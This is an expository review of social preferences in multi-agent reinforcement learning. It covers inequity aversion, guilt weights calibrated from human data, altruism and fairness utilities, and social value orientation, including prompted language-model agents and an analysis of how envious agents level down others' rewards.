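Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), in which a network learns both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic), and reinforces actions that lead to more reward than the critic estimated. Each agent learned from 24 copies of itself playing in parallel and could observe everyone's trace at each step. In a sweep over the weights, α = 5 and β = 0.05 gave the strongest results. Agents with neither penalty failed to reach a good outcome in either game.

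In Cleanup, groups of five agents that all had the guilt term earned a large collective return. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste while the others ate apples. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent that is ahead quickly learns that cleaning is the fastest way to reduce its penalty, because cleaning creates apples for others to eat. The guilt term therefore encourages cleaning without requiring agents to punish each other.

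This worked only if most of the group had the guilt term. A simple model in their appendix helps explain why. Over a short period, a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, which is larger, and the benefits of cooperation have not yet arrived. If x of the N agents cooperate and N is large, a guilty defector's utility is

d − β × (d − c) × x / N

This falls below c only when x/N is greater than 1/β. An effective weight of 2, for example, would make cooperation attractive only once more than half the group was cooperating. Because cooperating in this short period gives up reward with no gain for anyone, the condition also requires a weight above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. The traces can supply such a weight because they count each apple many times. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guilt works where several agents learn to cooperate early in training, which happens in Cleanup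 but not in Harvest.

They also checked whether guilty agents behave like people in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give another. Most people give between 10% and 50%. In their grid version, one agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends those it has not yet eaten to an agent in another room. Selfish agents never pressed it. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, although this could only reduce their extrinsic reward. In a related game, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples.

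### What envy did in Harvest

Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to noise, because who is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly. Envy helped much more, and a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable.

The envious agent achieved this with the fining beam. At α = 5 in a group of five, each point of a rival's lead lowers the agent's reward by 1.25 points per step. A 50-point fine wipes out the lead at once. A lead of one to four apples, depending on how many others are also ahead, is enough for the fine to immediately make up for the 1 point the agent loses by firing. Agents that over-harvest are the most likely to have such a lead, so the fines arrive when and where the damage is done. The other agents learn to take less, although the fines destroy a large part of what the group gains.

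In Cleanup the same weight had no positive effect. Fines can discourage agents from standing in the apple field, but they don't make cleaning more attractive. An agent still has to learn by trial and error to go to the water and fire a different beam.

The appendix's argument for envy assumes that defectors receive more of the fines than cooperators. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect this in Harvest. Moving away from an agent that fines others may itself mean leaving apples alone, and agents that fine others tend not to fine each other, to avoid retaliation. Neither effect is built into the reward, since the envy term applies to any agent that is ahead, whether or not it has over-harvested.

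### Early warnings and credit assignment

Both dilemmas are hard to learn because defecting brings an immediate benefit but does its damage much later. An agent that strips a patch of apples may run short of them hundreds of steps later, and its learning algorithm has to trace the shortage to that harvesting rather than to the many actions in between.

Hughes and colleagues suspected that inequity aversion helps mainly by giving agents an early signal of defection. A defector immediately earns more than the other agents, so it receives the guilt penalty almost immediately, and the others receive the envy penalty while it is still defecting. To test this, the researchers delayed the same intrinsic reward. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest.

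The penalties work partly as training signals that stand in for distant consequences. If they helped only by making unequal outcomes less valuable overall, delaying them should have mattered much less, since the agent would still have been penalized for inequality. But the delay changed which actions the penalties followed. A late penalty for eating too much may arrive while the agent is cleaning and discourage cleaning instead. The agents in a cooperative guilty group may have learned only which actions tend to come shortly before a penalty.

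Hughes and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Guilty agents are quite easy to exploit, so guilt has to be widespread in the group. The penalties depend on rewards already received rather than predicted ones, which causes problems in highly random games. The designer must also choose each agent's weights, and this choice matters most when some agents are in better positions than others. The method requires every agent to see what all the others earn, so Hughes and colleagues' privacy objection to group rewards applies to their own method too.

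### Taking the weight of guilt from people

Researchers usually find α and β by trying many values. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) instead took a guilt weight from human data. The data came from a published experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

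Mehta and Shah estimated how each type of outcome changed these ratings. They defined the guilt weight as the extra drop in happiness after a partner's bad result when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice, and estimated it at 1.118. They then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each episode had 20 rounds, and the agents took turns deciding. If the deciding agent took the risk and its partner got less than the lottery's expected value, the guilt weight times the shortfall was subtracted from the decider's reward.

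| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices | Total reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| Human participants | 0.484 | not applicable |

The agents with the weight of 1.118 came closest to human behavior, but this is weak evidence for calibration. The standard error of the estimate was 7.39, so the data are compatible with weights from roughly −13 to 16. Mehta and Shah report p = 0.44 and describe the number as a prior rather than a confirmed effect. The units don't match either, because the regression measures points of happiness per bad outcome while the agents' reward multiplies the weight by an amount of money. They also trained each condition from only one random seed, so the small difference between weights of 1 and 1.118 could easily be chance. The table does support the claim that a heavier penalty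 makes these agents choose the safe option more often and reduces their total reward somewhat.

Their penalty also differs from β because a decider incurs it when the partner gets less than the expected value, even if the decider did worse than the partner. Because the lottery resolves immediately, the experiment cannot show whether a weight measured this way would help in Cleanup, where timing matters so much.

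### Adding altruism and looking ahead

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper in the format of a 2022 conference that appeared online in July 2026, addressed the dependence on past rewards. Their agents apply a social utility to returns, the discounted rewards that follow an action, instead of to traces of what each agent has already earned. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

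u = [(1 − s) × (own return)^ρ + s × (other's return)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s is the prosocial share, and lower values of ρ give a stronger preference for equal returns. At ρ = 1 the utility is the ordinary weighted sum, and as ρ becomes very negative it approaches the smaller of the two returns. With s = 0.5, returns of 16 and 4 give a utility of 10 at ρ = 1, about 8.4 at ρ = 0.2 and close to 4 when ρ is very negative, while returns of 10 and 10 always give 10.

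This utility never falls when someone's return rises, so unlike the envy term, it never rewards an agent for lowering a richer agent's return. It can still make an agent give more weight to helping a poorer partner. Wei and colleagues report that their agents tend not to punish free-riders. They consider this a limitation because punishment helps sustain cooperation among people.

Pairs of agents trained in Cleanup for 50,000 episodes with s = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, and each method had ten runs. The cleaning beam was set to fail half the time to make the game harder. In the table, an equality of 1 means both agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything. An agent counts as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

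| Training reward | Joint reward per step | Equality | Runs with two cleaners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Average of both rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

The agents trained on the average reward earned much less, even though their goal was the joint reward, so a team reward again proved hard to learn from. In every run, one of these agents cleaned and the other ate apples. The inequity-averse pairs did little extra cleaning. They reached a fairly equal split mainly because the free-rider left some apples for the cleaner.

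Wei and colleagues also varied s and ρ separately. A larger prosocial share increased cleaning, although equality collapsed at the highest shares. A stronger concern for equality spread the work and rewards more evenly without increasing total cleaning. In Harvest, agents using the combined utility earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for those using the average reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. This comparison used two agents and a single random seed. Wei and colleagues describe tuning s and ρ for their own agents but not α and β for the inequity-averse ones, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to inequity aversion.

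### Estimating what others earn

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed the need for agents to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. During training, it can still see another agent's observations and actions, and it applies the same model to them to estimate what reward it would have received in the other's place. For example, if every agent gets one point for eating an apple, an agent that has eaten apples can recognize the reward when another agent eats one.

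The estimates can replace the true rewards in the inequity formula. Mohamed and colleagues also added a look-ahead, in which the agent uses its own critic to predict how much reward the other agent's position will bring. An agent can instead leave its reward unchanged and use the estimates only to update its policy, giving more credit to actions taken when the others' situations turned out better than its critic predicted. Mohamed and colleagues found that inequity aversion worked better in the reward and that a simple prosocial preference was safer in the policy update.

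They tuned each method on three random seeds, then trained it with PPO on eight new seeds for 5 million steps. Cleanup had five agents and Harvest had seven, and in the main experiments every agent could see the whole map. The inequity-averse agents with true rewards used the same intrinsic reward as the agents of Hughes and colleagues, so these runs also retest that earlier method.

| Agents | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, total | Harvest, poorest agent |
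|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5.4 | 211 | 27.9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 95.9 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 251.5 | 271 | 0.3 |
| Prosocial, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Prosocial, estimates in the policy update | 1,286 | 83.1 | 416 | 8.5 |

The 2018 Cleanup result held up, with inequity-averse agents earning almost four times as much as selfish ones. They earned even more without access to the true rewards, probably because the look-ahead credits a cleaning agent with the apples it will soon be able to eat. This removes most of the large apparent gap between that agent and one that has just eaten. Agents that compared true rewards stopped eating altogether when the guilt weight was strong.

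Inequity aversion also divided the work more evenly. The prosocial agents with true rewards produced the most apples, but the two poorest of them did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents with inequity aversion, estimates and the look-ahead each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

Inequity-averse agents with true rewards did badly in the Harvest retest. They either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, which is the only way to reach a total below zero. Results varied enormously between runs, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 4,576. The version with estimates avoided this partly because tuning had selected a weaker envy weight, which left its agents little reason to fire. The 2025 paper *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* also reports a poor result for inequity aversion, in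 a four-agent Harvest where two agents start closer to the apples. Together with the low score that Wei and colleagues measured, this makes the benefit of envy in Harvest look fragile. The later researchers used other learning methods, group sizes and maps, and were testing inequity aversion as a rival to their own methods, so their results don't refute the original one. But they do show that envious agents can't be relied on to settle into useful policing.

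Even in Cleanup, success depended on the setting. With true rewards, inequity-averse groups produced 820 apples with three agents but 345 with seven. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a 15-by-15 window and trained new groups, the version with estimates and the look-ahead earned nothing. The reward estimates were still accurate, correlating with the true rewards at 0.98 or higher. The look-ahead failed because the critic had to estimate values for parts of the map that it had not learned to value, and the agents reacted to gaps that did not exist. Adding the look-ahead also ruined cooperation among agents that saw the true rewards. Prosocial agents that used the estimates only in the policy update kept producing about 1,280 apples.

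Estimating others' rewards from one's own also assumes that everyone values the same things. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making each apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup. The poorest agent still earned 224 points when the inequity-averse agents used estimates, compared with 117 when they saw the true rewards. But the agents ate roughly equal numbers of apples under every method, so the two that valued apples more earned about twice the reward. Agents that could see this difference did not correct it, perhaps because their tuned guilt weight was low.

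## Social value orientation: giving agents a preferred split of reward

Inequity-averse agents all aim for an equal split of reward. With *social value orientation* (SVO), the designer chooses which split each agent prefers, from keeping everything to giving everything away. The concept comes from social psychology, where it describes how much weight a person gives to another's outcome relative to their own.

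### The ring of orientations

People's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma depend partly on what they expect the other player to do, so to measure preferences alone, psychologists use tasks in which one person decides the outcome for both. Someone who chooses $85 each over $100 for themselves and $10 for a stranger must care about more than their own payoff.

A person's preference for how to split outcomes with someone else is a direction on a graph whose horizontal axis is their own outcome and whose vertical axis is the other person's. The angle of that direction is the person's social value orientation (SVO).

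| Angle | Orientation | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | Altruistic | As much as possible for the other |
| 45° | Prosocial | The largest total |
| 0° | Individualistic | As much as possible for oneself |
| −45° | Competitive | The largest lead over the other |
| −90° | Sadistic | As little as possible for the other |

The angles form a full circle, so some describe people who want low rewards for themselves. At −135°, a person wants low rewards for both themselves and the other person.

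An SVO angle θ gives an agent the utility cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward. For θ between −90° and 90°, this is equivalent to putting a social weight of tan θ on the other's reward, which is 1 at 45° and −1 at −45°. Wei and colleagues also treat SVO as this kind of weighted sum.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a questionnaire now known as the Slider Measure. In each of its six main items, a person picks one of nine ways to allocate points. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, give the scoring formula:

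SVO = arctan[(average given to other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

Scores above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and lower scores as competitive. These bands are so coarse that an agent classed as individualistic can still gain from harming others. At −5°, for example, an agent's social weight is about −0.09, so it would gain about 3.4 points of utility from every hit with the fining beam in Cleanup or Harvest.

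The same score can also come from different motives. Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) count inequality aversion as a kind of prosociality distinct from maximizing the total payoff. On the Slider Measure, a person who always picks the most equal option scores about 37°, as does a person who maximizes the total and takes the larger share when the totals are practically the same. Only the second person would choose a split of 50 and 100 points over one of 63 and 68.

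### The given matrix and the effective matrix

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) brought SVO into multi-agent reinforcement learning through interdependence theory, which describes how people behave when their outcomes depend on each other. In this theory, a game's rules set a *given matrix* of payoffs. Each player uses their preferences to transform it into an *effective matrix*, then acts on that.

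In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, the first player's effective payoffs are listed below. A competitive player's effective payoff is its own reward minus the other player's.

| Orientation | Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| | Defect | 4 | 1 |
| Altruistic | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| | Defect | 0 | 1 |
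| Competitive | Cooperate | 0 | −4 |
| | Defect | 4 | 0 |

Cooperation is dominant for the altruist, and defection is dominant for the other two.

### A target angle and a penalty for missing it

McKee and colleagues don't use the weighted sum. They first calculate the *reward angle*, which describes how the group's rewards are actually split:

θ(R) = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

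Each agent has a target angle, θ*, and loses reward in proportion to how far the reward angle is from it:

U = own reward − k × |θ* − θ(R)|

The weight k, which McKee and colleagues call w, sets the strength of the penalty. The agent compares smoothed rewards, as in the work of Hughes and colleagues. If an agent has earned 10 and the others have averaged 20, the reward angle is about 63°, which is 18° from a target of 45° and 27° from a target of 90°.

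This formula changes the meaning of the angles. In the weighted sum, an agent at 45° is rewarded for increasing the total. With a target of 45°, it is penalized for earning more or less than the average of the others. That penalty is zero whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100, so an agent can also reach its target by destroying rewards.

A target of 0° also differs slightly from pure selfishness. If the agent's own reward is positive, the angle rises when the others earn more, so the agent can reduce its penalty by lowering their rewards. *SocialJax* implemented the same formula, and its results suggest that this is a problem in practice. The table compares the returns of ordinary selfish agents, which have no penalty, with those of agents given a target angle.

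| Game | Selfish, no penalty | 0° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 12 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 80 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 210 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 6 | 292 | 321 | 401 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 23 | 24 | 35 | 53 |

In Coins, an agent can take its partner's coins, which makes the partner lose points. Agents with a 0° target earned less than a third as much there as ordinary selfish agents. They earned almost nothing in Mushrooms, where some of the food benefits everyone. An incentive to keep others' rewards down would explain both results. However, *SocialJax* tuned the penalty weight only for the 90° target, and a badly chosen weight could also have hurt learning. A bad weight seems likely to have done so in the Arena, where even the 90° agents earned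 far less than the selfish ones.

Above 45°, the agents' targets conflict because each agent wants to earn less than the average of the others, and they can't all do so. Suppose each agent wants the others' average reward to be c times its own. Summing these targets over the group requires the total reward to equal c times itself. If rewards are positive, this is possible only when c is 1, so a group can satisfy a shared target only at 45°.

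McKee and colleagues tested only targets from 0° to 90°, the range closest to earlier work on reward sharing, so their experiments don't show how agents with explicitly competitive or sadistic targets behave.

### Uniform altruists and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play 1,000-step episodes. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. Both had the fining beam. Selfish agents used it so heavily at first that their returns were negative. They soon learned to stop punishing one another, but they did not learn to cooperate.

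For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing each agent's target from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. They set k to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, the values that gave uniform altruists the highest collective return. This may have put the other populations at a disadvantage.

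| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

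An equality of 1 again means a perfectly even split. The uniform 45° agents in HarvestPatch shared a small harvest almost evenly, as expected when the target concerns only the split. Uniform altruists produced more than twice as much, but a few of them received nearly all of it.

An altruist meets its target when it earns nothing and the others earn something. If no agent eats any apples, none of them meets its target. An agent that starts eating misses its target by at most 90° as long as rewards are positive, so further apples add little or nothing to its penalty. The other agents can then meet their own targets by leaving the apples to that agent. McKee and colleagues found that agents specialized this way, with most relying on the intrinsic reward and a few on the extrinsic one. They liken this to the lazy-agent problem because each agent learns only half of the task.

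The collective return doesn't show this inequality. If one agent earns 1,500 and four earn nothing, the total is high even though most agents get no reward. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median returns, the amount the middle agent earns, which rise only if rewards reach more of the population. Mixed populations had higher median returns than uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

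McKee and colleagues attribute the advantage to diversity, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The successful mixed populations had a mean of 75°, and the researchers didn't train a uniform population at that angle. They trained both kinds at 45°, where mixing made little difference. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets raised the median return slightly when the mean was high, but in Cleanup its effect was not statistically significant. In *SocialJax*, uniform agents at 67.5° earned most of what the altruists earned in both Cleanup and Harvest. A target somewhat short of complete altruism may account for much of the benefit by itself.

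Differences between agents within a mixed population are clearer. The researchers picked one high-performing population for each game, both with a mean target angle of 75°, and watched each for 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch. They also kept farther away from other agents, which spread the harvesting across patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more pollution and left for the river while apples were still in view. Agents with higher targets also tended to experience higher reward angles, although agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

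### Generalizing to unfamiliar partners

Agents that always train with the same kind of partner may do badly with other kinds. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) used SVO to create more varied training partners. They gave each agent the weighted sum of its own reward and the others' average reward, without a target or smoothing. They also included an agent at −15°, which has a social weight of about −0.27.

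Three of their games are two-player versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents walk around a map collecting green items for cooperation and red items for defection. When one agent hits the other with a beam, the mix of items each has collected determines the payoffs. The researchers trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, using three random seeds. The higher an agent's angle, the more cooperative its mix of items. Four ordinary selfish agents trained in the same way behaved much like one another.

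The fourth game was a five-player version of Mushrooms, with an extra agent at 90°. Agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that reward others, while agents with low or negative angles ate those that reward only the eater ("eater-only" mushrooms). These agents also ate some orange mushrooms, which take 0.1 points from the eater and destroy each eater-only mushroom on the map with probability 0.25. An agent has little reason to eat an orange mushroom unless it gains from others' losses.

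The researchers then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent to play against them. They tested it with partners it had not encountered in training, including agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect, and tit-for-tat agents, which copy their partner's last move. In each test, the best agent scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The table shows each agent's average score over all tests.

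| Game | Trained against varied SVO agents | Trained against selfish agents | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Varied partners helped a little in the Stag Hunt, where the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to defect against cooperators and give way to defectors. It scored worse there than an agent trained against selfish partners, mainly because most of the test partners tended to defect. In Mushrooms, adding partly trained versions of the partners helped much more than varying their SVO. Adding them raised the score to 0.764 with SVO partners and 0.846 with selfish ones.

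In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new agent learned to defect against everyone. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 0 for being exploited and 1 for mutual defection, which makes cooperation dominant for any agent with an SVO angle above about 34°. The agents at 60° and 75° therefore cooperated whatever their partner did, and the other two always defected. A selfish learner does best by defecting against all of them, so prosocial partners can teach it to exploit them. None of the training partners made cooperation depend on how the new agent behaved, so it had no chance to learn that a partner might stop cooperating if it defected.

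### Writing the angle into a prompt

Since 2025, researchers have also given SVO to language-model agents, usually by describing it in the prompt. The model receives no shaped reward and its weights don't change, so these experiments test whether a model can act out an orientation, not whether it can learn one.

*Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025) compared agents told to be proself or prosocial while they traded resources. The proself agents more often delivered less than they had promised. They also finished with less on average (300, compared with 343 for the prosocial agents), and their results varied more. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave models specific social value orientation angles in Port of Mars, a game in which players maintain a shared colony while pursuing their own goals. Proself players were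 much more likely to ask for more in a trade than they offered.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, report that less altruistic leaders in Port of Mars were better at keeping the colony alive, possibly because they pressured others into contributing. Their own results mostly show the opposite. In their experiment, groups of agents harvested a shared resource for up to six rounds. Leaders had angles from −45° to 90°, while the other agents had no assigned orientation. Some groups kept one leader throughout, and others elected one of four candidates each round. The table gives averages over ten runs with prompts that encouraged honesty. "Survived" is the share of runs in which the resource lasted.

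| Leadership | Total harvest, 8 agents | Survived | Equality | Total harvest, 20 agents | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 0% | 0.76 | 100 | 0% |
| Competitive | 101 | 0% | 0.78 | 105 | 10% |
| Individualistic | 165 | 40% | 0.76 | 111 | 10% |
| Prosocial | 221 | 90% | 0.97 | 173 | 100% |
| Altruistic | 182 | 80% | 0.90 | 137 | 70% |
| Elected, one candidate of each type | 179 | 50% | 0.75 | 160 | 90% |
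| Elected, mostly self-interested candidates | 171 | 50% | 0.72 | 207 | 100% |

With eight agents, a single prosocial leader did better than any mixture. Voters strongly favored prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. But candidates also harvested, and competitive ones took much more than their share, which made the mixed groups less equal. When the prompts allowed deception, the total for groups with mostly self-interested candidates fell from 171 to 122.

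With 20 agents, those groups had the highest total. At the average regrowth rate, each agent could safely take 2.5 units per round from a full stock. The prosocial leaders took only about 1.5 and the altruists often less than 1, so a few greedier agents used what the others left. The altruists in *SocialJax* similarly wasted resources in Harvest, sometimes leaving apples they could have eaten without harming regrowth. The larger groups in the table also used a different model, GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, so group size may not be the only cause.

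Saponara and colleagues compared language models with people in the Centipede Game. Two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take 75% of a growing sum or pass the decision to the other player. The sum starts at 40 and rises by 40 each turn, for six turns. If neither player stops, they get nothing in one version and split the sum equally in the other. The researchers gave eight models SVO questionnaire answers from people in an earlier experiment and asked the models to play accordingly.

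A higher SVO made the models less likely to stop, except on the last turn of the version that ends with nothing for either player, where passing would hurt both. The models had evidently done more than associate "prosocial" with passing. On average, the SVO profiles reduced the gap between the models' choices and people's by 36% in the version with an equal ending and by 25% in the version that ends with nothing. In the latter, however, an agent that stopped at random half the time resembled people more closely than six of the eight models did.

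The models' own orientations were much less consistent. Saponara and colleagues gave the models the questionnaire without assigning a profile, and some answers changed when they reversed the order of the options. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when choosing for itself and as prosocial when predicting what a participant would choose. Across the models, the scores had no detectable relationship with how they played the Centipede Game by default.

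## When equality is reached by destroying others' rewards

An agent that dislikes inequality can reduce it by helping whoever has less or by harming whoever has more. The envy term and the penalty for missing a 45° target can both shrink when a richer agent loses reward, even if nobody gains from the loss. Philosophers call this *leveling down*, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

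Hughes and colleagues give the clearest example in Take apples, a small game in their appendix. Two agents are in separate rooms, and the left room has twice as many apples as the right. The agent on the right can press a button that removes every apple the left agent has not yet collected but adds none to the right room. Selfish agents never pressed it, but envious agents did.

Suppose the rooms hold 20 and 10 apples. If the right agent presses the button once the left agent has eaten 10, both finish with 10. The equality score used in these experiments rises from 0.83 to 1, while the total falls from 30 to 20. An agent with envy but no guilt has no reason to wait, because if it presses the button immediately, the left agent gets nothing and the right agent's utility is still 10.

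In a companion game, Give apples, the richer agent can press a button to add apples to the other room without losing any reward itself, and guilty agents did this significantly more often than selfish ones. Neither game offered a choice between helping and destroying. In a two-player game, an envious agent that is behind gains 1 + α from getting another apple and α from its rival losing one. At α = 5, these gains are 6 and 5, so the agent prefers getting an apple, but it will destroy its rival's apple instead if that is slightly easier.

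### What a fine is worth to an envious agent

In Harvest, envious agents made the group sustainable by fining others. Hughes and colleagues call this cooperation "grossly inefficient" because the fines destroyed huge amounts of the group's reward. The loss is the difference between the number of apples eaten and the collective return. Each fine that lands removes 51 points in total, so a group that eats 1,000 apples and lands ten fines has a return of only 490. The paper's sustainability score, which is the average time at which agents collect positive rewards, would not reflect this loss.

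The incentive to fire is easy to calculate for five agents with α = 5 and no guilt, ignoring the smoothing of rewards over time. Each point of a rival's lead lowers the agent's utility by α / (N − 1), or 1.25. Suppose all four others are ahead and the target leads by L points, where L is at most 49. Firing then has three effects:

- The agent loses 1 point directly.
- It falls one point further behind each of the three agents it did not hit, which costs another 3.75.
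- The target's lead disappears, which saves 1.25 × L.

The fine is worth imposing when 1.25 × L is greater than 4.75, so the target must lead by more than 3.8 points. If only the target is ahead, a lead of more than 0.8 points is enough.

Even a much weaker envy term leaves some incentive to fine others. At α = 0.09, fining another agent increases the shooter's shaped reward if the target leads by at least 49 points, even if everyone else is also ahead. Smoothing strengthens this incentive because the shot reduces the shooter's own reward once, while the envy penalty applies at every step until the gap closes. With γλ = 0.95, a 50-point fine takes about 76 steps to fade to one point in the smoothed rewards.

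The beam also destroys far more reward than is needed to eliminate the agent's envy. If the target leads by 4 points, the other 46 points of the fine do nothing to reduce that envy at that moment. A guilt weight of β = 0.05 would hardly deter the agent from firing, because the shot removes an envy penalty of 5 and, by leaving the target 45 points behind the agent, adds a guilt penalty of only about 0.56.

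If the target is also envious, it has a much stronger reason to fire back. By wiping out a 45-point lead, it avoids losing about 56 points of utility and gives up at most 4.75. A chain of such retaliation could explain the negative totals that Mohamed and colleagues measured in Harvest.

### When guilt wastes the agent's own reward

Guilt never rewards an agent for harming someone who is ahead, but a strong enough guilt term can make the agent throw away its own reward. An agent ahead of everyone gains from discarding a point only if β exceeds 1. If it is ahead of two agents and behind two others, discarding a point also increases its envy, so β must exceed 2 + α. Fehr and Schmidt excluded β ≥ 1 because they found it implausible that anyone would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

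Fehr and Schmidt's limit on the guilt weight applies to a single payoff. With smoothed rewards, a guilt weight of only 0.05 can cancel an apple's reward, and some of Mohamed and colleagues' agents stopped eating altogether. A designer can therefore stay far below the limit and still produce the behavior it was meant to exclude.

### The 45° target, in degrees and in radians

The social value orientation penalty of McKee and colleagues can also reward leveling down. Suppose an agent with a 45° target has 4 points, the others average 10, and it can pay 1 point to lower their average by 6. The reward angle falls from arctan(10/4), or 68.2°, to arctan(4/3), or 53.1°. The agent is now 15.1° closer to its target. At k = 0.2, the weight used in HarvestPatch, whether this is worth a point depends on the unit:

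- In degrees, the penalty falls by 0.2 × 15.1, or about 3 points, so destruction leaves the agent 2 points better off.
- In radians, the same change is 0.263, which saves only 0.05 points, so the agent loses by paying.

At k = 0.1, the weight used in Cleanup, the savings are 1.5 points and 0.03 points, so the answers are the same.

McKee and colleagues give the target angles in degrees but do not say which unit the penalty uses. Radians seem much more likely. The spreads of 5.6° and 11.3° in their mixed populations match π/32 and π/16 radians after rounding, and standard arctangent functions return radians. Radians also give the penalty a more sensible size. At k = 0.2, missing the target by 90° would subtract about 0.3 points per step in radians but 18 in degrees, and an apple is worth only 1 point.

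On this reading, destruction doesn't increase the agent's reward immediately, but smoothing could still make it do so later. The agent's running total and the others' fade at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same until someone earns a new reward. If no one did, the agent would save 0.05 points per step and make up its initial loss after about 20 steps. New apples would usually change the ratio before then, so this is close to the best case for destruction.

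Unlike envy, the penalty discourages an agent from destroying too much. If an agent with 4 points uses the actual fining beam on one of four others with 10 points each, its own score drops to 3 and the others' average drops to −2.5. The angle becomes about −40°, which is 85° from the target, up from 23° before the shot. The shot leaves this agent worse off in either unit, though an envious agent would welcome it.

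### People who pay to destroy money

People also give up money to make others poorer. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested 116 people, mostly students, in anonymous groups of four. Each person received money to bet with. Two people in each group, chosen by the alphabetical order of their surnames, received more in each round and a further gift afterward. Before the final stage, these two had an average of about £11 each, and the other two had about £6.

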